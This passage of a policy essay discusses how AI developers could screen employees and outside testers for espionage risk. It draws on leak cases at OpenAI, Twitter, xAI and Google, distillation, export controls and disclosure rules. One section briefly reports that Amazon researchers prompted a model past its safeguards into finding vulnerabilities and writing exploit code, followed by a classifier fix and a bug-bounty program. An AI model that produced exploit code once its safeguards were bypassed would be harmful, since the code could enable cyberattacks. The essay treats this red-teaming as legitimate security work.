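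In November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September. They said many of them involved "what may be trade secrets," according to *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that summarizes CNBC. If that is right, someone had been recording at OpenAI for weeks before staff found the device. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* that prosecutors also accused Alfozan of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential documents.

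The evidence of foreign direction did not grow in the same way. The defense told the court that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrong to presume their investigation was complete. In October, Judge Alex Tse had kept Alfozan in custody as a flight risk and had objected when the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay any bond. On November 24, Tse released him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

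The case cannot yet count as an example of foreign espionage, though a bail ruling does not decide guilt and prosecutors may still bring other charges. If the jury finds that Alfozan planted the recorder for his own reasons, his Saudi ties would have been a misleading clue. OpenAI said in October that it had no sign that he had improperly taken model weights, source code or customer data. He allegedly recorded conversations in a room where executives discussed research, product plans and dealings with the government.

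### A Saudi official's payments to a Twitter employee

Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. In December 2014 a Saudi official met him in London and gave him a luxury watch, which Abouammo later advertised online as worth $42,000. After the meeting, Abouammo began looking up private information about several Twitter accounts, including at least one belonging to an influential critic of the Saudi royal family. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty*, the official paid $100,000 in early 2015 into a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father, and Abouammo moved the money to the United States in small transfers with false descriptions.

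Abouammo left Twitter in May 2015. The official then sent him another $100,000 and apologized for paying late, and Abouammo asked whether the official wanted more information from the company. In 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, conspiracy, fraud, money laundering and falsifying a record, but acquitted him on five of the fraud counts.

Abouammo's is the only one of the four cases in which a jury's finding that someone secretly worked for a foreign government has stood, and the American rules do not treat that government as a country of concern. An AI developer that copied the malign-program definition would therefore have had no ground to refuse access to someone in his position, even if he had admitted the whole arrangement, although any sensible employer would have fired him for it.

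Twitter already required employees to report gifts from people who had business dealings with the company, but Abouammo accepted the watch and the money in secret. Paying through his father's bank account made the bribe harder to find. The White House memorandum's definition of a financial conflict extends to a spouse or dependent child, so a form based on it would have covered Abouammo's own income but not his father's account.

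Twitter's rule did not prevent any of the spying, but it may have helped after the fact. Prosecutors relied partly on the duty to report gifts when they described Abouammo's obligations to his employer. When FBI agents questioned him at home in October 2018, more than three years after he had left Twitter, he lied to them and produced a false invoice for one of the payments, which gave the government more to charge him with.

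### xAI and a domestic rival

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, in federal court in California. The complaint alleged that Li copied confidential material about the Grok models to a personal system in late July, after he had accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI shares, and that he resigned a few days later. xAI said it discovered the copying in August during a routine review of security logs, and that Li then admitted in writing that he had taken files.

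The alleged beneficiary was another American company, so a rule about foreign ties would not have applied. A form that asked about every outside position, as the federal forms do, might have required him to disclose the OpenAI job once he accepted it, but no government list would treat a job at an American competitor as a reason to refuse access.

Taking a job with a rival is also normal in the industry. California law makes most noncompete agreements unenforceable, so an engineer there can usually leave one AI company and join another immediately. An engineer who takes only general skills has done nothing wrong. Employers therefore gain little from treating a job offer as a security violation and a great deal from checking what a departing employee has copied.

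### The four cases compared

| | Ding, Google | Alfozan, OpenAI | Abouammo, Twitter | Li, xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | Two Chinese companies, then an application to a Shanghai talent plan | Role at a Saudi venture firm; alleged messages with a Saudi royal | Watch and $200,000 from a Saudi official | Job offer from OpenAI |
| Would a form ask? | Yes | Yes for the firm, probably not for the messages | Yes for gifts and income | Not if it covered only foreign ties |
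| Declared? | No | Unknown, but the firm announced the role | No | Unknown |
| When the tie began | Three years after hiring | The firm's role began before hiring | While employed | While employed |
| What exposed it | An investor talk, after monitoring caught a late upload | Staff found the recorder; cameras led to him | An FBI investigation | Security logs, according to xAI |
| Proved in court | Theft of trade secrets | Nothing yet | Secret work for a foreign government | Nothing |

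Three of the four ties arose after the company had hired the person, so a disclosure form at hiring would have caught only Alfozan's role at the venture firm. That tie was public, and nobody has shown that it led to the recording. To catch the other three, employers would have needed regular updates or a duty to report new ties promptly, but the two people juries convicted were already hiding their ties.

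Checking outside records could have done more than a form alone. Investors heard about Ding's role at Zhisuan at a conference, so someone who searched Chinese business news or company records in late 2023 might have found it. But Abouammo's payments were in a relative's name in Lebanon, so an employer would have had almost no lawful way to see them.

A list of countries of concern would have drawn attention only to Ding, partly because two of the four cases involve Saudi Arabia. Four cases are too few to show how leaks divide among countries. Ding's case fits the official account of the threat from China fairly well, while the Twitter case shows that a friendly government can also pay an insider.

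In three of the cases, the companies found the leak, or the crucial part of it, by monitoring systems and rooms or by following up on what they had learned about an employee's conduct. Log reviews and cameras work regardless of motive, so they also cover people with no foreign tie, but they often detect leaks late. Google missed almost a year of copying because Ding disguised it, and network logs don't show a recorder in a conference room.

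### Copying a model without an insider

An AI model can lose much of its value to a company without any employee or researcher betraying the company. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI warned in September 2026 that AI companies based in China were distilling leading American models.

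Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The copier sends many questions to the stronger model, records the answers and, where available, the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to respond the same way. The copier never sees the weights. Developers use the same technique legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. When a competitor does it through customer accounts, the developer has to look for suspicious patterns in the traffic, such as huge volumes of similar questions or many accounts acting together.

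Personnel checks do not cover this kind of copying, because the copier may be an ordinary paying customer. Such copying also affects the value of screening researchers, because a rival has less reason to bribe someone testing a released model if it can learn a good deal from that model by paying for access. The rival still has reason to recruit people who know things the public product does not reveal, such as training methods, or who can query a model before its release.

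A tester with early access could also collect outputs for distillation. But the developer can limit the number of queries and record all of them. The limit would restrain a dishonest tester regardless of what she wrote on a disclosure form.

### Counterintelligence hiring

AI companies have responded to the threat of espionage partly by hiring people who used to work in counterintelligence. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, a company that tracks employment.

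| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not given | Not given | 16 |

Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. The figures count new hires rather than total staff, and they depend on how Revelio classifies jobs. Both AI labs have grown quickly, so some of the increase may reflect that growth. The companies have also recruited senior former officials as advisers and directors. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, on its board in 2024, and Anthropic appointed David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, to its national security advisory council in 2025.

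Counterintelligence staff could make disclosure more useful, because someone has to read the contract behind a declared post, ask the applicant about it and compare the answer with other records. Anthropic hired 33 such staff in less than a year, while the Pentagon had two people to oversee its academic research awards. The hiring figures do not show how many of those hired review employees or outside researchers and how many track hackers. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, told Reuters that demand for experienced people exceeds supply, which will make such reviews harder for smaller companies.

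Counterintelligence staff also look for approaches that never produce a contract. In November 2026 Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. He lost his post as chief executive in the scandal. Nvidia's board does not think the relationship compromised company or national secrets, and China has denied any espionage. A research disclosure form would not have asked about the relationship.

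Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that an approach may begin with a business introduction, a conference or a dating app. He listed warning signs such as a relationship that moves unusually fast, repeated questions about sensitive business and encouragement to keep secrets. Employees can learn to report these signs, which is a form of disclosure, but this works best for people who don't want to be recruited. Such training could have helped the GE Aviation engineer whom Chinese intelligence invited to lecture in Nanjing. It would probably have done little to stop Ding, who was seeking Chinese investors himself.

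### How far the cases go

Four cases are too few to estimate how often leakers have foreign ties or how often they hide them. Ding and Abouammo both hid theirs, but even if half of all leakers with foreign ties declared them, two chosen at random would both have hidden theirs a quarter of the time. Cases with a hidden tie are also more likely to reach a jury and become known, because concealment helps prosecutors prove intent.

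The record also leaves out any leak that a form prevented. Suppose an engineer reports a consulting offer from a foreign company, and his manager tells him to decline it or moves him off a sensitive project. If he would otherwise have leaked, the form has worked, but there is no crime to investigate or report in the news. We can therefore conclude from these cases that a form without outside checks would probably not have stopped Ding or Abouammo, but not that disclosure never stops a leak.

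All four were employees and had different opportunities from an outside researcher. Ding had a company laptop, a network account and almost a year in which to copy files. Alfozan could walk past the conference room on different days, and Abouammo could look up users at work. A tester who queries a model through a monitored interface for a week can do none of this. She could still pass on what she learned, and the developer would have fewer chances to notice because it does not see her at work every day or control her other computers. She also has no salary or unvested stock from the developer to lose.

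The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model is the best-known one to involve outside researchers, and no foreign tie is known to have played a part in it. Any approved recipient could have made the model public, so screening would have had to work on every one of them to prevent a leak.

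## Applying the rules to researchers who want model access

Federal grant rules require researchers to disclose their posts, money and contracts, but not their nationality. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a cruder screen for two AI models, based on nationality rather than those ties.

### Eighteen days of access by nationality

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for cyberdefense. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. According to a copy that Bloomberg obtained and 凤凰网 relayed, Anthropic had to apply for case-by-case licenses before letting any foreign person anywhere use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply.

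The letter covered foreigners inside the United States under the deemed export rule, which treats a company's release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's country. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, an analysis on the national security law forum Just Security, notes that the department has often sent private letters telling chip companies to get a license before dealing with particular customers. It calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented because the order covered every foreign national in the world and models that had faced no export controls before.

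Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the order also covered the company's own foreign staff. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it shut both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A form modeled on the grant rules would not have shown users' nationality either.

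Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable past its safeguards so that it identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested weaker models, including competitors' models, and found that they could do the same tasks. The government feared that hostile users could bypass the safeguards. No foreign researcher had leaked anything, but the government responded by cutting off access for foreigners in general, including foreign testers. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and under the order its British staff would have needed a license to continue.

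On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On June 30 it withdrew the controls, including those on deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He also wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

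None of those conditions concerned nationality. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. In effect, the government dropped a limit on who could use the model after Anthropic tightened the limits on what the model would do for anyone.

Companies still have to plan for another such letter. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers to consider whether they need internal controls to check users' nationality. Screening for leakers by nationality does poorly on the known cases. It would have kept out Linwei Ding, who stole from Google, but not Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen whom a Saudi official paid for information about Twitter users. It would also exclude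 much of the field. Georgetown's CSET found that, as of July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were born or educated abroad.

### Screening by contacts and access

That figure comes from *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 Just Security article in which Khawam and Schnabel proposed that AI companies vet foreign staff individually. Their proposal starts from the technology control plan, which sets out who in a company may access controlled technology and on what conditions. Defense contractors, chipmakers and research universities have used such plans for decades. The Commerce Department expects a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

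For the screening, Khawam and Schnabel borrow a test from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American rules on exporting military technology. Under one section of those rules, nationality alone does not bar someone from access. An employer can instead check whether the person has "substantive contacts" with certain countries, which include:

- regular travel there;
- continuing contact with the country's agents or nationals;
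- ongoing business or financial ties;
- other conduct that suggests the person might pass technology on.

The employer should screen people according to how much damage they could do. Most staff would need only a check of immigration status and government lists. People who query unreleased models, or who test a model's knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks, would also have their contacts reviewed. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face something close to a security clearance, with a detailed questionnaire and continuing checks for risks such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability.

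Khawam and Schnabel wrote about employees, and their scheme is an awkward fit for outside researchers. Nearly every outside tester of an unreleased model would start at the middle level, because testing the model requires querying it. A researcher allowed to retrain the model could remove its safeguards, so she would belong at the top level with the engineers who handle the weights. A clearance-style review could easily take longer than her test.

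The contacts test also falls more heavily on researchers with family in the countries it covers. A researcher born in Shanghai who calls her parents every week and visits them every summer has regular travel and continuing contact with Chinese nationals. Supporters can reply that contacts only trigger a review of whether anything suggests a risk. This is better than a ban because she can respond to the reviewer's concerns, but a reviewer with many files and a deadline may treat the contacts themselves as evidence of risk. Because the test covers only particular countries, a developer that copied it unchanged could also miss a researcher paid by someone in a friendly country. The definition of a malign talent program has the same gap.

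Vetting also leaves the export question open. Some answers from a model may count as controlled technology, and a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon could release such information to whoever runs it. Existing exceptions let companies share certain technology with nationals of partner countries without a license. No comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, and the arms regulations have a policy of denying licenses for them. Khawam and Schnabel conclude that a company may have to exclude some people from tests designed to elicit weapons information, while still letting them work with the model in general. The same would presumably apply to an outside evaluator who is a Chinese national, even one with a clean record.

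### The offer of government help

A company reviewing researchers' contacts on its own knows little about foreign intelligence services. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, offers some help. The memorandum, which is separate from the 2021 research disclosure memorandum NSPM-33, directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking models, and "assisting with personnel vetting." The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), stresses that participation is voluntary.

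Khawam and Schnabel think government help with checking applicants could also ease a legal problem. When a California employer hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant, state law requires the employer to disclose the nature of the inquiry, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. If the government did the checking, it could keep the evidence and send the company only a recommendation.

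That arrangement protects sources but puts applicants at a disadvantage. Feng Tao, the Kansas chemist, was investigated after a tip from someone who had tried to extort money from him. If a company turned a researcher away on an unexplained federal recommendation, the researcher would not learn what the accusation was or who had made it. The company could not correct a mistake, because it would not know the reasons either.

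The 120 days ended on October 3, 2026. The memorandum does not require agencies to publish what they set up, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether any company has received help with vetting. It also does not specify whether "personnel" includes visiting researchers. Anthropic told the Financial Times in November that it runs its own strict personnel vetting (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

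### What access programs ask now

Companies decide mainly by looking at the model and the applicant's organization, and they publish few questions about money. Alongside Fable's return, Anthropic announced a program on HackerOne, a platform through which security researchers report flaws to companies. Researchers can use it to submit ways around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also proposed four measures of how serious such a finding is:

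- how much it adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how easily someone could turn it into an attack;
- how easily others could find it.

All four concern the finding, and the announcement set no condition on who employs or pays the researcher. That is sensible for a public model, because the researcher sees only what other customers can see.

Anthropic chose which organizations could use Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, and in June the government approved which American ones could return first. OpenAI likewise limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, Sobhan reports. Choosing organizations is quick, but it leaves each partner to decide whether to ask its staff about foreign ties. Programs that admit individuals fall in between. When OpenAI invited outsiders in 2025 to attack the biology safeguards of its ChatGPT agent, applicants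 had to give their name, affiliation and relevant experience, and those accepted signed a nondisclosure agreement. An affiliation identifies one employer, but not a second post, a consulting contract or a start-up.

Even a fuller form works only if the applicant is who she claims to be. Anthropic warned investors before its stock market listing that people using false identities had sought jobs there and that it expected more to try. Someone using a false name can also invent a clean list of affiliations, so a developer has to confirm identity before relying on the answers. Checking identity also intrudes less than reviewing contacts, and it disadvantages foreign researchers only if they have trouble proving who they are.

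### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

European law offers a worked example of screening outside researchers who want a company's data. The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms, and its Article 40 lets approved researchers obtain internal data from the largest ones, meaning platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union. The detailed rules for such requests took effect in October 2025. A "vetted researcher" has to meet several conditions:

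- she belongs to a research organization, such as a university or a nonprofit institute;
- she is independent of commercial interests;
- her application discloses who funds the research;
- she can keep the data secure and confidential, and describes how;
- the access is necessary and proportionate to the research;
- the research concerns risks to society in the EU, or measures against them;
- she will publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time.

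The article doesn't require her to list foreign posts, and its funding question covers only the project's funding. It mainly addresses commercial bias and careless handling of personal data. Hiding a contract with a foreign ministry would break the rules if the contract paid for the research, but a contract on another subject might not come up at all.

The most useful feature of the EU's Digital Services Act for AI developers is that a regulator, rather than the company, decides which researchers get access. A national regulator, called the Digital Services Coordinator, vets the researcher and sends the platform a request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, but only if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the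 same purpose. The regulator can withdraw the researcher's status if she no longer meets the conditions, but it must first let her respond.

Parts of Article 40 would transfer badly to unreleased AI models, which it was not written for. A developer would be unlikely to send model weights to a university, even one with a server secure enough to hold platform data. A researcher without an institution cannot qualify for internal data, which would rule out some of the people who test AI models. An evaluator who has a week before launch could not wait months for a regulator to approve a request, so the regulator would have to approve people in advance and then judge only the particular project.

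### The grant rules, part by part

The table sets the parts of the federal rules beside what a developer would need in their place.

| Part | Federal grants | Private model access |
|---|---|---|
| Who discloses | Senior and key personnel, usually not graduate students | Everyone who can use the model or read the transcripts |
| What they list | All posts, programs and research support | The same for deep access, and less for supervised querying |
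| What disqualifies | Certain harmful terms plus a sponsor tied to a country of concern or a listed body | The harmful terms, whoever the sponsor is |
| When they update | Yearly, or when the agency asks | Before each project, and promptly if a new tie arises during it |
| Who vouches for them | Their university | A host organization, if they have one |
| Penalty for lying | Loss of funding, exclusion from government awards, lawsuits, prosecution | Loss of access, a contract claim, possibly prosecution for fraud |
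| Who hears a challenge | The agency, usually through the university | Nobody, unless the developer appoints someone |

The first change is to require a disclosure from everyone with access. Federal agencies rely on disclosure by the professor who leads a project, but any student with a login could leak material. The developer issues the logins, so it can easily ask each holder to sign a disclosure. If a professor wants to share transcripts with four students, all five people should file. This also removes an incentive to give the sensitive work to whoever has the least to disclose.

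The definition of a malign program needs more revision. It does not cover secret duties to companies in friendly countries, so a developer could drop the sponsor test and keep only the terms related to leaks, such as unauthorized transfer of information and a duty to hide the contract. The developer could also add a term that the federal list lacks, an obligation to show results to a sponsor before showing them to the developer or the public.

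### Who vouches for an independent researcher

In the federal system, universities train researchers, review contracts, certify that their staff know the rules and answer the agency's questions. Independent researchers who live on small grants have no institution to do this for them, and neither do testers who have just left an AI company. Some of them work in the areas where developers want outside help.

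A developer could require a researcher with no institution to find a host, such as an evaluation nonprofit, that takes responsibility for her. The developer would then have a second signature and a contact at the host. But this would give a few hosts control over who may criticize AI companies, and a small host may know the researcher no better than the developer does. The developer could instead accept her signature alone and do more checks itself, by confirming her identity, speaking to two people who have worked with her, and reading her funding agreements. That seems proportionate for someone who will only query a model under supervision for a week.

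An independent body could make screening more efficient by checking each researcher once and issuing a certificate that several companies accept for a fixed period. Researchers would not have to file the same form with every company, and the companies would not see their funding details. But one wrong refusal would shut a researcher out of all of those companies, so the body would need a better appeal process than any single company does.

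### What replaces the False Claims Act

A private developer cannot collect the triple damages that the government can claim under the False Claims Act. It also doesn't benefit from the Act's reward for insiders, who can sue over fraud on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. If a tester lies on the developer's disclosure form, the developer can end her access and sue for breach of contract, but it would have to prove the losses the lie caused, and a postdoc has little money to pay damages. Trade secret law lets the developer sue someone who takes or passes on its secrets, but it does not cover a false answer on a form.

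The wire fraud statute may cover part of the gap. The Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that a newspaper's confidential business information was property that someone could obtain by fraud. A prosecutor might argue that a tester who hid a contract in order to see a company's secrets had obtained property by a material lie, even if she was unpaid. But the statute is an unreliable safeguard, because prosecutors would probably bring such a case only if secrets had left the company, and the failures of the China Initiative give them reason to hesitate over cases based only on an omission.

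Weak penalties reduce the incentive to disclose. In the earlier calculation, a grant applicant caught hiding a tie lost three grants in all, so with a 10 percent chance of being caught, she did better to disclose as long as the agency refused fewer than 30 percent of those who disclosed. Suppose a tester who is caught loses her current project and, on average, half of a future one. At the same chance of being caught, she does better to disclose only if the company refuses fewer than 15 percent. If five companies shared names and all dropped her, she would lose her current project and half a future project at each company, and the threshold would rise to 35 percent. A shared blacklist would encourage honesty, but it would also multiply the damage from a false match between two people with the same name.

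A developer that can impose only weak penalties has to be lenient about the ties people disclose if it wants honest answers. It can refuse access to applicants who lie in answer to a direct question, and grant access with conditions to most who declare ties. This policy would also scare off fewer applicants, since many scientists of Chinese descent told surveyors they feared legal trouble over mistakes on forms.

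Under the June letter, Anthropic, rather than a foreign user, faced prosecution if it gave someone unlicensed access. When a company bears that risk and gains little from any one outside tester, the legally safe choice is to refuse every doubtful applicant. Khawam and Schnabel recommend a published federal standard for acceptable vetting, which would give companies some protection when they approve applicants.

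### Appeals

Researchers who lose a federal grant over a tie can contest the decision, usually through their university, but those turned away by an AI company have no such right. The company can refuse anyone, subject to laws against discrimination, and it need not reply.

Short testing periods make the problem worse. If a test lasts a week, an appeal that takes a month ends after the model is on sale. A workable process would have to start earlier, for example by letting researchers apply before any particular model is ready. The company could then give its reason for a refusal in a sentence ("your contract with X obliges you to share results"), allow the researcher a few days to respond, and leave the decision to someone outside the team that develops or publicizes the model. The letter in which the Pentagon explains a refusal is a reasonable template.

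### A company that screens its own critics

Unlike a funding agency, an AI developer has a stake in how a researcher's results come out. If outside testers find that its new model can help plan a cyberattack, the launch may be delayed or the government may intervene. After Amazon's researchers reported their findings on Fable, Anthropic lost use of its newest models for more than two weeks. Any company that saw this learned that one outside report can seriously hurt its business.

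An AI company that requires disclosure forms would learn who funds its critics, including which foundation pays for a hostile study, which journalism fellowship a researcher holds and which rival has her on a retainer. It could refuse her access and cite her "ties" as the reason when it really disliked her last paper. The refusal would look prudent, and she could hardly prove otherwise. Disclosure could also bias the decision without any bad intentions, because staff who are already annoyed with a critic will find her funding suspicious more readily than a friend's.

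The developer can fairly reply that it is legally responsible for its secrets and has to know something about the people it lets in. A foreign state could also fund a critic to get a look at an unreleased model, so critics cannot be exempt from questions.

Several measures would limit the abuse. The reviewers could work outside the company, as under Article 40, and send it only an approval, a refusal or a list of conditions. If the review has to stay inside the company, the security staff could keep the forms from the people who handle publicity and research, and delete the forms when access ends. The company could promise in writing not to refuse anyone because of past or expected findings. It could also publish how many applicants it refused each year and the general reasons. A determined company could get around any of these measures, but using outside reviewers would remove most of the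 opportunity for abuse.

Researchers should also disclose their ties to the developer to readers of their findings. A tester whom the developer pays, or who hopes for a job there, has a conflict of interest that may soften her report. Readers need to know about that conflict at least as much as the company needs to know about her foreign contracts.

### A professor with a declared post at a listed university

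Suppose a developer copied the grant rules as they stood in December 2026, and three people applied to test an unreleased model.

The first is an American computer science professor who spends two months a year at a Chinese university on the Pentagon's Section 1286 list and has declared the post everywhere. His contract contains none of the harmful terms, so he can truthfully certify that he is not in a malign program, but the newer Pentagon and NSF rules on listed institutions would still exclude him. If the developer followed those rules, it would refuse him access whatever the terms of his contract.

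A conduct-based reviewer would ask whether the researcher has to report on his work elsewhere, who pays him, whether he works with the university's military laboratories and what equipment he takes with him. His travel and salary clearly count as substantive contacts, so she would examine his answers closely. Even if every answer is good, there is a serious argument for refusing him. China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens and organizations to support state intelligence work, and an employer that controls his salary and visa can make demands that are not in his contract.

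The decision on a professor who holds a post in China should depend on the access he wants. If he wants to query the model for a week at the developer's offices, the worst he could take away is some knowledge of its abilities and weaknesses. The developer could accept that risk for a good tester, on the condition that he not carry credentials or notes to China. If he wants to retrain the model or read its internal activity, the developer could ask him to give up the post first, then wait a while before granting access. Refusing him all access would encourage other professors to leave such posts off their disclosure forms.

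### An independent researcher paid by a rival lab

The second applicant works alone and has a consulting contract with another American AI company. Under the grant rules, she would have to list the contract as other support, but this would have almost no consequences. Her sponsor is neither a foreign body nor on a government list, so the arrangement cannot be a malign program. She also has no university that might manage the conflict of interest.

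She would also pass the substantive-contacts test, because it screens for ties to particular countries. Yet she may be the most direct commercial risk of the three. She could tell her client in conversation, without copying a file, what the unreleased model can do, when it will launch and how its safeguards work. If the client were a Chinese AI company, the federal rules would become relevant, because passing on the same information could then harm national security.

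A review focused on her duties would ask whether the client has any right to her work or time during the test, whether it asked her to apply, and whether she will tell it anything before she publishes. If the answer to all three is no, the developer could let her query the model under a confidentiality agreement, withhold details of training, and require her to give both companies her results at the same time. If the client is paying her to run this particular test, the client should say so openly and negotiate with the developer as one company with another.

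A flat ban on funding from rival companies would be a bad rule, because AI companies pay for a good deal of outside safety research, some of it jointly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a common AI Safety Fund in 2023, and a strict ban could disqualify its grantees at every company. It would also have kept Amazon's researchers from testing a competitor's model, since Amazon develops models too. When an applicant works for a rival, the conflict of interest of the company granting access matters most, so someone outside that company should make the decision.

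### A postdoc with an undeclared start-up

The third applicant is a postdoctoral researcher who has told nobody that he owns a third of a foreign AI startup run by a friend from graduate school. Federal rules might not require him to disclose it, because postdocs often fall outside the senior and key personnel who must file. If he did have to file, leaving the company off the form would be a violation, though whether anyone noticed would depend on the agency.

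The conduct-based check asks about business ties directly, but he can lie on a questionnaire as easily as on a form. Its advantage is that someone might also search the foreign company register, look at his travel or call a former colleague. If the start-up is registered in his name in a country with public records, an afternoon may be enough to find it. If his friend holds the shares for him, probably only an intelligence service would find them. He might also found the company a month after the test begins, when the check is already over. Ding, for example, founded his company nearly four years after joining Google.

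If the reviewer does find it, she should ask him about it before she decides. Most omissions are innocent, and he may have thought that an unpaid stake in a friend's company did not count. If he explains honestly, the developer could treat the stake as an ordinary conflict of interest and limit him to queries or ask him to sell. If he denies any connection to the company when asked directly, the developer has good reason to refuse him for lying, whatever the company does.

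A screen is least likely to catch the postdoc, the applicant it most needs to catch. The professor and the consultant answered truthfully, and the harder problem was deciding what to do with their answers. If the screen misses the postdoc, the developer's protection depends on what he can access once he is admitted.

### Limits on what access exposes

*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that after a conference room at OpenAI was bugged, security researchers drew a similar lesson for employees and called for tighter control over what staff can reach. Such limits apply to foreign spies and careless colleagues alike. Companies already limit access to their buildings this way. Constantin reports that staff from the rest of Meta cannot enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab, and that even senior vice presidents need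 approval to visit.

For outside researchers, the main tools are supervised sessions, limits on the number of queries, an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, and logs. Khawam and Schnabel point out that logs have to change for AI. An ordinary log shows who opened which file, but a model can produce sensitive information that no file contained, so the developer needs to record the questions and answers. Anthropic did this for Fable's customers, keeping their data for 30 days so that it could investigate ways around the safeguards. Logs also give an honest tester evidence to cite if anyone later accuses her.

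A screen prevents less loss when access is already limited. Suppose, for illustration, that 4 of 2,000 applicants intend to leak, and each could take secrets worth 100 units. Without any protection the developer loses 400 units, and a screen that stops half of the leakers saves 200. If supervised access through an interface cuts what each can take by 80 percent, the loss without a screen falls to 80, and the same screen saves only 40. The screen still wrongly flags or frightens away as many honest people as before.

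The tradeoff is different for researchers who receive a copy of the model's weights. Query limits and supervision do little at that point because they can't get the copy back, and a single leaker can expose the whole model. A thorough check of the person is therefore worth much more, even if it turns away some honest applicants. Meta's approval of individual researchers did not prevent the LLaMA leak, but an interface that kept the weights on Meta's servers would have.

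Limits on access hinder research in ways that disclosure does not. A supervised tester with a capped number of queries may miss a dangerous ability, and some research needs the model's internal activity, which a narrow interface hides. Full logs also let the developer see which weaknesses a critic is probing, so it could prepare its reply before she publishes or train the model to pass her test without fixing the underlying problem. An outside body might instead hold the logs and open them only if there were signs of a leak.

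Neither method prevents every risk. A tester could still describe the model's abilities to a friend from memory a year after her access ends, when no one is recording. A signed confidentiality agreement and truthful disclosure of who pays her offer some protection, because she knows what she owes and to whom, and the developer would know where to look if information leaked.
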